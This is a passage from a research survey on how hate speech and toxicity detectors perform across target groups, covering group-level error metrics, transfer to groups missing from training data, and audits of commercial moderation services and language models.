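A threshold can also remove one measure for a group while leaving the others. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested detectors on 20,000 Civil Comments and left out groups with fewer than 50 examples, including Hindus and atheists. Eight groups remained. Calculating BNSP AUC, which shows missed attacks, also required 50 toxic comments about the group. Only white people, Christians, women and men had enough. For the other four groups, Black, Muslim, Jewish, and gay or lesbian people, the paper could measure false alarms but not missed attacks.

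That shortage was partly avoidable, because Surana used a random ninth of the 1.8 million comments and kept only a tenth of those for testing. The full set has almost 11,000 comments that mention gay or lesbian people, 28% of which are toxic. A larger test sample would have left fewer comments for training but made it possible to measure missed attacks on more groups.

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) set the minimum at 100 examples for each combination of identity and label. Its model did worst on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, classifying 44.0% correctly. The minimums of 50, 100 and 500 are all defensible, but the choice affects which groups can rank worst.

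### One name does not test the others

HateCheck's shared templates include 325 hateful sentences for each group. If a detector flags all 325 about Muslims, that is strong evidence that it detects hostility in those sentences when they contain the word "Muslims", but much weaker evidence that it would do so if they said "Islamists", "Mohammedans" or "people who go to that mosque". As a test of whether the detector can handle other names for the group, the 325 sentences are closer to one example than to 325, because they all use the same name.

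The early version of Perspective performed very differently on different names for overlapping groups. The table shows BPSN AUC on the template sentences for that version and for a later one that Jigsaw trained on extra harmless examples. A low value means false alarms.

| Identity term | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
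| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| lgbtq | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A test that used only "lgbtq" would have found no problem, even though the problem with "homosexual" was severe. The worst term also changed from "homosexual" to "gay" after the extra training, so a developer who kept testing only "homosexual" would have overestimated the improvement.

The names of individual people can have similar effects. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. A platform that flagged comments scoring above 0.8 would have flagged only the first.

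Human labels partly solve this problem. The Civil Comments raters could mark a comment about "same-sex marriage" as mentioning gay people even if it used none of the usual identity terms. But the resulting score averages over whatever wording commenters used, so good results on a common name for a group can hide failures on a rare one. Templates with several names for each group would show those failures, though they would require writing and checking more sentences.

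### Should every group have the same error rate?

If a detector has the same miss rate for every group, an attack is equally likely to be detected whichever group it targets, but groups that are attacked more often still see more hate. If one group receives 10,000 attacks a day and another receives 100, a detector that misses 5% of each will leave up 500 attacks on the first group and five on the second.

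A platform could instead try to minimise the total number of missed attacks. That would help the most attacked groups, but it would give the platform little reason to improve detection for a rarely attacked group. Suppose the detector misses 40% of the 100 daily attacks on the smaller target. Catching every attack on that target would add 40 detections a day, while cutting the miss rate for the larger target from 5% to 4% would add 100. Equal miss rates are a better aim for anyone who thinks a person's protection should not depend on how often other people attack their group.

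Equal error rates can also conflict with other reasonable aims, such as making flags equally reliable for every group. In the Civil Comments data, 28% of comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with 14% of those that mention women. Suppose a detector misses 10% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups. About 78% of its flags on comments that mention gay or lesbian people will be correct, but only 59% of its flags on comments that mention women. If a detector raises any false alarms and has equal error rates across groups, its flags will be more reliable for groups with a higher share of toxic comments.

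Surana's fairness measure is based on calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 really are toxic. Surana's standard model had an average calibration error of 0.013 over all comments but 0.144 on comments that mention Jewish people. Giving rare groups more weight in training raised the BPSN AUC for all eight groups but made some confident false alarms more common. The share of harmless comments mentioning white people that the model scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. The extra calibration error for white and Black people roughly tripled, and the BNSP AUC fell for every group Surana could measure it for.

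Some of those calibration gaps may come from small samples, where this measure tends to be too high because it counts random variation as error. Only 83 comments mentioned Jewish people, compared with 18,217 that mentioned none of the identities, and the three largest groups had the three smallest gaps.

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) argues for comparing false positive rates rather than calibration, because calibration does not reflect what users experience. It also warns that the choice of test data leaves "significant wiggle room" in the result. A company could narrow the measured gap between groups by picking easier examples for the group with the worst rate.

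A developer can also equalise error rates by making the detector worse. In the eight-group example, a detector that missed 40% of hate against all eight groups would have no gaps, but seven groups would be worse off and older people would be no better off. Publishing each group's error rates alongside the gaps makes this easy to spot.

How much a gap matters depends on what a platform does with the scores. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" too highly. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. But if moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner than those without it.

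## Whether detectors recognise hate against groups missing from their training data

A detector may catch attacks on a group that no benchmark covers. "I hate Sikhs" differs from "I hate Muslims" by one word, so a classifier that has learned from many sentences like the second may well flag the first. Researchers call this transfer. A short list of tested groups does limited harm if transfer works well, but if it works badly, a good score on seven groups is weak evidence of how well a detector handles an eighth.

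In experiments since 2022, detectors have lost anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points out of 100 when tested on groups missing from their training data. Much of this variation comes from how the tests were designed.

### What a classifier learns from hateful posts

A classifier learns any feature of the training posts that helps it match the human labels. Some, such as "disgusting" or "should all be killed", could appear in an attack on anyone. Others are specific to hate against one group. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) lists the words most typical of hate against each of ten groups. Besides slurs and group names, these include "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. Learning to connect "oven" with antisemitism would not help a classifier recognise hate against Sikhs.

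A detector that recognises a threat in a post about one group can miss the same words in a post about another. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, to mark the threats in a post. It marked "should be shot" in a post about lesbians but missed it in a post about Indigenous Australians. The second post also reported other people's opinions, so the group was not the only difference. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that models learn insults in combination with particular groups. People compare immigrants to parasites more often than they compare women to parasites, so a model may learn that "are parasites" is an insult only when it follows the names of certain groups.

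Something similar happens between languages. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) found that detectors trained in one language often recognised explicit or extreme hate in another, but struggled with hate that relies on social or historical background.

### Training on one group and testing on another

Yoder and colleagues ran the broadest of the early experiments. They took posts from four existing datasets and built a separate collection for each of ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, Jews, white people and Christians. In every collection, 30% of the texts were hateful. They then trained DistilBERT on one group at a time and tested it on all ten.

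F1 for hateful texts combines the share of hate a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. It often fell from over 70 out of 100 on the group the classifier had trained on to under 40 on a different group, which is lower than the 46 a detector would score by flagging every text.

The losses were smaller between groups of the same kind. For example, a classifier trained on one racial group did better on other racial groups than on women. Classifiers also transferred better between race and religion than from either to gender and sexuality, perhaps because people who write hate speech often confuse race and religion and treat "Muslim" and "Arab" as the same thing. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalised made less difference.

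HateCheck tests only one group for most characteristics, and none defined by age. A good score on Muslims is therefore better evidence about Hindus, another religious group, than about older people. Yoder and colleagues could not measure transfer to age groups because the datasets had too few attacks based on age to meet their minimum of 900.

The collections ranged from 1,816 training texts for Christians to 27,960 for women. Yoder and colleagues doubt that this difference in size explains the pattern, because classifiers trained on small collections still did well on similar groups.

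Detectors can also perform worse on groups that are present in the training data but rare. Shah (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, found that accuracy on one large dataset was 37% lower for Black women, who had too few labelled examples, and 12% lower for immigrants, who are targeted with a distinct style of hate speech.

### Why another study found almost no loss

Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, divided equally between religion, gender, race, politics and sports. They trained a classifier on one subject, tested it on another, and divided its score by that of a classifier trained on the second subject:

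recovery = score after training on another subject ÷ score after training on the same subject

The average recovery was 96% in English and 92% in Turkish. Gender was the hardest subject to recover in English, at 91%.

The English figure could be high even if the classifier became much worse at recognising hateful tweets. The score was an average over three labels (hateful, offensive and normal), weighted by the number of tweets with each label, and only 7.3% of the English tweets were hateful. If F1 on hateful tweets fell from 60 to 30 and nothing else changed, the overall score would drop by about two points. From a starting score of 80, that would still be a recovery of 97%.

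The Turkish result is better evidence of transfer because 28% of those tweets were hateful. But Toraman and colleagues sorted tweets by keywords such as "church" or "refugee", not by target. A tweet in the religion collection might insult a politician, and a classifier trained on the politics collection would easily detect that.

### More data can matter more than the right group

In *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) avoided some of these problems by using a single dataset, HateXplain, whose annotators recorded the group for harmless posts as well as hateful ones. They kept only posts about a single characteristic and left out gender and origin, which each had fewer than 60 hateful posts. The table shows the average F1 over three labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

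| Trained on posts about | Tested on race | Tested on religion | Tested on sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Religion | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

On average, the classifiers scored 0.483 on the characteristic they had trained on and 0.450 on the others, a fairly small loss. However, the best classifier for posts about sexual orientation was the one trained on race, which beat the one trained on sexual orientation by 0.08. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data, since race had the most posts and sexual orientation the fewest.

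All these scores are low, though, and the classifiers were weak even by 2022 standards, so their scores had less room to fall when the target group changed.

Ludwig and colleagues also tried giving the classifier unlabelled posts about the new characteristic. In the most successful method, they used the classifier to label these posts, added its most confident predictions to the training data and trained it again. The average score on the new characteristic rose from 0.450 to 0.498, but about half of that gain came from other changes, mainly training on equal numbers of hateful, offensive and normal posts.

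The method can also backfire, because the classifier learns from posts it has mislabelled. After training on labelled posts about race and unlabelled posts about religion, one classifier treated the words "hate jews" as evidence that a post was not hate speech. It labelled one post as merely offensive even though the post openly declared hatred of Jews.

### Leaving out one of HateCheck's groups

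Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, took versions of BERT already trained on tweets and trained them further on HateCheck sentences, leaving out every sentence about one group. They then tested the models on the sentences they had left out, and repeated this for each of HateCheck's seven groups.

Accuracy on the missing groups was significantly higher than for models trained only on tweets. The gap between missing and included groups was also much narrower than the gap between missing and included kinds of sentence, such as threats or questions. Although HateCheck has no sentences about men, one model corrected its mistake on a real tweet that called men disgusting, raising its estimated probability that the tweet was hateful from 21% to 98%.

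But the test was easy, because the model only had to learn that the group's name makes no difference. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 421 of the 553 HateCheck templates that name a group have versions for all seven groups that are identical except for the name. The model was trained on half of the sentences about the six remaining groups. If it was tested on "Muslims are scum", there was therefore about a 98% chance (1 − 0.5⁶) that it had already seen at least one of the six other versions.

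Detectors can still handle a new group name in a familiar sentence, which is the simplest form of transfer. But the training that raised scores on HateCheck's missing groups also made the models significantly worse on real tweets, so they were not better detectors overall.

### New groups and new phrasing

A detector may fail on a new dataset because of unfamiliar phrasing rather than unfamiliar groups. Two studies from 2025 help to separate these two effects.

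Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, trained three older kinds of classifier on tweets about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. An earlier team collected these tweets by searching for a group's name followed by a negative verb, so most had the same grammar. Parent and colleagues then tested the classifiers on more varied tweets, some about the same four groups and some about others. The scores are average F1 out of 100.

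| Classifier | Original tweets, four groups | Varied tweets, same four groups | Varied tweets, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 52.4 | 50.8 |

Changing the tweets but not the groups lowered scores by 8 to 18 points, and changing the groups lowered them by another 2 to 8. Parent and colleagues concluded that the groups were not the main problem. That conclusion is clearly right for two of the classifiers, but for Naive Bayes the two losses were about equal. The random forest's score had already fallen almost to 50, about what guessing would achieve, so its small further loss is not evidence of good transfer.

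Parent and colleagues avoided large language models because the models' training data might have included the test tweets. Calabrese and colleagues used large language models but tested them on new, machine-written posts to reduce that risk. They trained Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on real posts, then tested them on posts about groups missing from the training set, including pregnant women, veterans, people with serious diseases, Mongolians and Ukrainians.

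Two of their tests draw hostile phrases from the same pool, but only one uses groups missing from the training data, so comparing them gives a fairly clean estimate of how much a new group lowers scores. The models had to label each post as one of four kinds of hate or as "not hateful". Some chose a label directly, while others first marked the phrases in the post that identified a target, a threat and so on. Scores are out of 100, and the last two columns are in points.

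| Model and method | Familiar groups | New groups | Loss | Loss after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, label only | 56.4 | 50.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma, marked phrases | 60.4 | 55.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama, label only | 56.0 | 50.7 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama, marked phrases | 59.3 | 51.8 | 8 | 4 |

For the last column, Calabrese and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the training data with machine-written posts in which each hostile phrase appeared equally often with every group. This forced the models to learn that a phrase like "are parasites" is an insult whichever group it targets. The loss shrank in all four cases, though in three of them partly because scores on familiar groups fell slightly.

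These scores don't measure how many attacks the models missed, because calling a threat an insult also counted as an error. The test labels are also noisy, since an expert who checked a sample agreed with about 76% of them. A loss of 5 to 8 points is still a reasonable estimate for models of this size, far below the 30 points that Yoder and colleagues often found with an older model.

### Language models have already read about most groups

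A group can be missing from a language model's labelled examples but still appear in its other training text. Gemma had no labelled examples of hate against veterans in the experiment above, but it could use information from the huge amount of internet text it was trained on, which certainly mentioned veterans. A nickname that people invent after a model's training ends is a harder test, because the model may have no information about whom it refers to.

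*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that language models did not do best on the groups that hate speech datasets cover most, which suggests that labelled hate speech is not the main source of their skill. It scored eight models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, on ten groups by AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The averages were highest for LGBTQ+ people (0.69) and Christians (0.67) and lowest for women (0.57) and Black people (0.58). Muslims were also near the bottom at 0.59. All three of these low-scoring groups are common subjects of hate speech datasets.

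All eight models did best on LGBTQ+ people or Christians and worst on women or Black people, so a developer can't assume that problems will appear only with lesser-known groups. The texts differed from group to group, however, and the ones about women may have been harder. The models are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

### Poor and homeless people

Abuse of poor people, which some researchers call aporophobia, is an example of hate with its own vocabulary. Kiritchenko, Curto and colleagues (2023) showed in *Aporophobia* that it occurs on social media and argued that existing datasets and detectors could not handle it adequately.

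Many of the same researchers then built a dataset for *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025). They collected English tweets from late 2022 that contained terms such as "homeless", "the poor" and "welfare recipients". They chose 15 relevant topics, including crime, drugs and smell, and labelled 1,816 tweets on those topics. In 520 tweets the writer expressed contempt for poor people or fear of them, in 723 the writer described or criticised other people's hostility, and the other 573 did neither.

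Some of this abuse is blunt, such as "Poor people should be euthanized", one of their examples. A detector that had learned about threats to any group would probably recognise it easily. Much of the abuse is closer to "poor people tend to abuse alcohol", which contains no slur or threat. Other common themes are laziness, crime and the idea that homeless people chose their situation. Some posts combine poverty with race, such as the false claim that only Black people are on welfare.

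Two existing detectors of toxicity and hate speech did badly on these tweets, apparently because their training did not transfer to this group, but training on the right group did not solve the problem. After training on 1,230 of the tweets, RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, scored an F1 of 64 out of 100 on the rest, the best result of any system. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, scored 59 with instructions alone and 63 after seeing nine examples, nearly matching RoBERTa.

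One reason is that the task is hard even for people. Two annotators working separately gave the same label to only 71% of the tweets. Another is that a tweet's words alone don't reliably show whether it is hostile. RoBERTa wrongly found hostility, either the writer's own or someone else's, in more than half of the tweets that contained neither. It mistook a warning that heroin can leave you homeless for an attack on homeless people, and made the same mistake with a news item about a homeless shelter director arrested for dealing drugs. It had apparently learned to associate drugs and homelessness with abuse, but not to tell who was accusing whom.

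Curto and colleagues also note that most of the hostile tweets do not break platforms' rules on hate speech. A detector that does not flag "poor people tend to abuse alcohol" may be working as intended. The result is therefore stronger evidence that detectors miss prejudice against poor people than that they miss hate speech against them.

### Disabled people

HateCheck covers disabled people, but only with blunt sentences that could be about any group. A classifier can label many of these correctly with little relevant training, as the one trained on the Davidson tweets did.

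Ablemist comments often sound polite, such as praise for a wheelchair user who does something ordinary, or telling someone with an invisible condition that they don't look disabled. Phutane and colleagues (2025) collected 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people and had AI systems and human participants rate them. The AI systems rated the comments less toxic than disabled people did, and rated ableism inconsistently.

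If a platform lowers its threshold for flagging posts to make up for low ratings, the detector might also flag harmless ones. A compliment to a disabled colleague, for example, can use nearly the same words as a patronising remark.

### Dalits, older people and Roma

None of the transfer experiments above reports a separate score for Dalits, older people or Roma. The wording of abuse against these groups gives some idea of where a detector trained on other groups would perform poorly.

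Much abuse of Dalits refers to caste occupations or to "reservation", India's system of reserved university places and government jobs. Calling a Dalit doctor a "quota" doctor implies that she is incompetent. A detector trained mainly on American posts would be unlikely to link "quota" with caste. A surname can also reveal someone's caste without any caste word in the post. A 2024 research contest on Tamil posts covered caste but put caste hate and hate against migrants under the same label, so a system could do well overall while being much worse at detecting one of them.

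Detectors often have difficulty recognising that a hateful post about older people is about age. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some social media users called the virus the "boomer remover". The phrase contains no slur or threat, so a detector would have to link "boomer" to older people and "remover" to their deaths. By contrast, any detector that has learned what "vermin" implies about other groups should easily recognise "old people are vermin" as hateful.

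Attacks on Roma draw on stereotypes about theft and begging, but the names for the group are also ambiguous. "Gypsy" is an insult in some places, while many British Gypsies use it for themselves. "Roma" is also the Italian name for Rome and for one of its football clubs, so "I hate Roma" may come from a fan of another team. Simply adding the word to HateCheck's templates would produce some sentences with doubtful labels. Italian researchers included Roma alongside immigrants and Muslims in a 2020 hate speech contest, but the ranking did not score the three groups separately.

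### What a small loss means for an untested group

The evidence suggests that detectors transfer fairly well to new groups when the attack is blunt. Training on some of HateCheck's groups improved detection of hate against the groups left out, and the language models tested by Calabrese and colleagues scored only 5 to 8 points lower on new groups. A detector that catches "Muslims are scum" will probably catch "Sikhs are scum", so leaving Sikhs out of a test of such sentences is less serious than it first appears.

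Even a small drop in the detection rate for an untested group can matter a great deal to the people affected. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks on the groups in its benchmark but only 90% of attacks on an untested group. It would miss 10% of attacks on the untested group, twice the 5% it misses for the benchmark groups.

Transfer to new groups is much less reliable for stereotypes and coded language. Adding a group's name to existing templates would not reveal the problem, because a detector could catch every version of "[group] are scum" and still miss "quota doctor" and "boomer remover". Finding those failures requires examples written or collected for each group, preferably with help from people who know how its members are insulted.

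## How moderation services treat a wider range of groups

Companies that sell moderation services keep most of their training data private, so outsiders can't remove a group from it and see what happens, but they can send a service the same sentences about many groups and compare the scores. Audits of this kind have found that services score attacks on social classes and generations well below attacks on racial groups. They have also found that false alarms can be most common in sentences about Muslims, gay people and other groups that hate speech datasets often cover.

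### The same sentences about 125 groups

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on 125 groups. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", a group's name, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society", and an optional ending. The endings ranged from "and we can't let them continue unchecked" to "and they need to be exterminated".

The paper reports 55 hostile phrases and 958,500 hateful sentences, but these figures don't match. Each sentence can have one of 70 endings or none, so 55 phrases would give 2 × 125 × 55 × 71 = 976,250 sentences. With 54 phrases the total is exactly 958,500, which also fits the 7,668 sentences reported for each group, so 54 is probably the right number. Positive and neutral sentences bring the full set to about 1.34 million.

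Of the 71 versions of the hateful sentences, 45 end with a strong incitement or a specific call to action, such as to burn down a building, and only one has no ending. The average scores therefore mostly reflect very extreme sentences.

The systems were:

- two moderation services, OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest and one from the French company Mistral
- four general language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 24.11 and DeepSeek V3
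- Perspective.

Fasching and Lelkes give no test dates, but DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024 and the paper in July 2025. They asked the language models for a rating from 1 to 10 and a yes-or-no decision on flagging. The prompt did not define hate speech or list any protected groups.

### Age scores close to class

The table shows each category's average score across all seven systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many of its names are slurs that the paper masks in print. The paper does not list the names by category, so the slur counts come from sorting the names by subject. This puts 21 names under race, while the paper reports 20, so the count of 15 slurs could be one too high. The other categories with masked slurs match the reported sizes.

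| Category | Names | Masked slurs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 8 | 5 | 0.822 |
| Race | 20 | 15 | 0.786 |
| Gender | 9 | 6 | 0.769 |
| Religion | 13 | 1 | 0.737 |
| Disability | 13 | 4 | 0.719 |
| Occupation | 3 | 0 | 0.696 |
| Immigration status | 6 | 1 | 0.686 |
| Age | 5 | 0 | 0.599 |
| Class | 10 | 0 | 0.576 |
| Education | 9 | 0 | 0.557 |
| Ideology | 17 | 0 | 0.557 |
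| Interest groups | 12 | 0 | 0.500 |

Age scored only 0.023 higher than class, even though discrimination law often protects age and often doesn't protect class. The systems treated attacks on age groups more like attacks on rich or poor people than like attacks on a religion.

The five names for age groups appear to be Boomers, "geezers", Gen X, Millennials and Gen Z. The list does not include "old people", "pensioners" or "teenagers". People often complain about Boomers and Millennials half-jokingly, which may have lowered the scores. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the systems would treat the same sentences about pensioners.

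Slurs explain only part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The three highest-scoring categories are the only ones in which most of the names are slurs, and a slur can raise a score regardless of the rest of the sentence. The systems' average scores for sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur ranged from 0.810 to 1.0, while Perspective gave the same sentences only 0.627 when they were about "Asians". But religion has one slur among 13 names and still averaged 0.737, well above age and class.

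How hateful a sentence is also depends on which group it names. Few people would call "All Nazis are evil" hate speech, unlike "All Hindus are evil." The list includes Nazis, fascists and members of the Ku Klux Klan alongside Democrats and Conservatives, which makes the average for ideology hard to interpret.

Even a list of 125 group names has large gaps. Seven of the 13 religious names refer to Christians or particular Christian denominations, and none refer to Sikhs or Buddhists. Roma, Dalits and Indigenous peoples are also missing.

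### Why the scores are not error rates

The average score of 0.576 for class doesn't show what share of the attacks the systems missed. Suppose a service flags any text that scores above 0.4. If ten attacks on poor people all score 0.55, it flags all ten. If five score 1.0 and five score 0.1, the average is still 0.55, but the service misses half.

The seven systems don't all use the same scale. The two moderation services return a confidence score for whether a text breaks a rule. The language models rated how severe the hate was, and Fasching and Lelkes converted those ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The published spreads for these models are multiples of one-ninth, so a rating of 1 probably became 0 and a rating of 10 became 1. A rating of 5, which the prompt described as "moderate hate speech", would then be 0.444.

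Perspective measures toxicity, not hate speech specifically. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (*Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026) explain that Perspective's scores do not correspond to how severe a text is or how many people would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike almost any real website.

Systems also flag texts at different scores. Fasching and Lelkes estimated from the pattern of decisions that Mistral's service flags texts scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 would lead to a flag from OpenAI but not from Mistral. The language models had no fixed cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged nearly every sentence containing the worst anti-Black slur, regardless of how it rated the sentence, but needed a higher rating to flag sentences about some other groups.

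Comparing two groups within one system avoids most of these problems, although even then a higher average does not always mean more flags.

### How far the systems disagree

Mistral's moderation service had the highest average over all the hateful sentences, at 0.943, followed by Mistral Large at 0.797. DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's service averaged between 0.583 and 0.714. GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Perspective 0.514.

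The table compares a religious group with a political label for six of the systems.

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

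Fasching and Lelkes treat such differences as inconsistency, and they are inconsistent for a user whose post stays up on one site but is removed from another. But some of the differences may come from different rules. OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but not political opinion, so its service should score attacks on Christians higher than attacks on a political group. Mistral's service scored attacks on both groups almost the same, which would make sense for a site that removes calls for violence against anyone.

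Prompt wording probably doesn't explain why the language models disagree. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, repeating each test ten times, and each model gave very similar answers throughout. Mistral Large is harder to compare with the other models because it often refused to rate sentences containing slurs.

The study cannot show which system was right, because it had no human ratings of the sentences. Fasching and Lelkes were planning to compare the scores with people's perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

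Fasching and Lelkes also tested positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people." Sentences without slurs had average scores below 0.02 on most systems, but about 0.1 on Perspective and Mistral's service. Mistral's averages were above 0.1 for blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers, though still far below its cutoff. It scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's score as a false positive, but a moderator could reasonably want to remove praise for the Klan.

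The systems' scores differed even more for positive sentences that contained slurs. When the slurs were against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142.

### Missed hate and false alarms in five services

Hartmann and colleagues covered only eight groups, but most of their tests used texts with human labels, so they could measure errors. They sent more than five million queries to the five commercial services. The main tests ran from March 3 to April 15, 2024, and a repeat in June and July gave consistent results. OpenAI's model was text-moderation-001, which is older than the one Fasching and Lelkes tested, and Google's was based on PaLM 2. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not disclose their model versions.

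The table shows results on ToxiGen, where most of the hate is implied, and HateXplain, where it is more explicit.

| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
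| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI is probably a mistake. Hartmann and colleagues report that OpenAI's service was 70.3% accurate on ToxiGen and that half of the texts were hateful. Since the service flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts, that accuracy implies it missed about 53.8% of the hateful ones. The same calculation reproduces the published accuracy of the other four services.

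All five services missed more hate on ToxiGen and raised more false alarms on HateXplain. No single threshold would fix both problems.

The errors also differed by group. Services tended to flag too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. Microsoft's service had particular trouble with the last two groups. Google's service instead flagged far too many harmless texts about disabled people.

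No group got the worst results from every service. On ToxiGen, four of the services separated hateful from harmless texts best when the texts were about women. OpenAI's did worst on women, with an AUC of 82%, and best on disabled people, with 93%. Only 202 texts were about women, so small differences may be due to chance. Google's AUC for disabled people was 41%, which is worse than guessing. A company that switches moderation services could therefore improve protection for one group and weaken it for another without changing its own rules.

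### How a well-covered group gets false alarms

Hartmann and colleagues measured how much a group's name affects the score by replacing terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 compared with its replacement, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05.

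The HateXplain sentences used in this test could lead a classifier to associate neutral terms for groups with hate speech. Of the sentences that contained a neutral term for one of the groups, 85% were labelled as hate speech. The share was 97% for terms referring to Muslims, 89% for Jews, 76% for LGBTQ+ people and 71% for women.

A classifier trained on those sentences could flag every mention of Muslims and be right 97% of the time. On a news site where 50 of every 1,000 comments mentioning Muslims are hateful, it would catch all 50 but wrongly flag the other 950. Muslims appear often in its training data, but almost entirely as targets. Dixon and colleagues reduced this kind of imbalance by adding harmless passages to their training data.

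This mechanism is plausible for the commercial services, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it without seeing their training data. Hartmann and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the opposite pattern, in which services often scored terms for Latino and Asian people lower than "white" and also missed more of the hate against them. The training data may have had too few attacks on these groups. But some of the difference in scores may come from a high score for "white" rather than a low one for "Asian", since "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, higher than the same sentence with "straight" or "male".

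The swapping test gave no reliable result for disabled people. The template sentences provided no suitable pairs, and HateXplain provided only 31.

Hartmann and colleagues then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a score by hiding words and observing the change. On ToxiGen, 26 of the 50 words or word clusters that contributed most to Google's false alarms were identity terms. Two of the researchers also read 928 false alarms and 1,086 missed texts to work out what had gone wrong:

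- Neutral mentions of a marginalised group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false alarms, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's.
- Descriptions of hateful events or topics that did not endorse them made up another 35% of Google's false alarms.
- Unfamiliar or indirect names for the target accounted for 8% to 15% of each service's missed hate.

Some of these apparent errors came from mislabeled texts. The researchers judged that 2% to 13% of each service's false alarms were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of the texts it missed were not.

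Identity terms don't explain every false alarm. Many of the top-scoring tweets in HateDay were offensive but not hateful, as were an average of 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% in the 2026 follow-up by Tonneau and colleagues.

### Machine-written hate about 34 groups

*HateBench* tested eight detectors, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, on texts about 34 groups written by six language models. Language models can write about any group on request, so the researchers could include refugees and other groups that some older datasets leave out. Three researchers labelled the texts and found 3,641 hateful, or about 107 per group. All the texts came from six short prompts, so they are probably less varied than real abuse.

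Perspective's F1 score, which here averages performance on hateful and harmless texts, ranged from 0.667 for gay people to 0.933 for Christians. On posts written by people, the order was quite different. Perspective's lowest score was 0.619, for migrant workers, and its score for gay people was 0.804. A ranking of groups based on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another.

F1 can't show whether missed hate or false alarms caused the low score for gay people. False alarms are a likely cause, because "gay" was the most influential word for all three detectors whose top words the paper lists (Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate). OpenAI's list also included "men" and "atheists".

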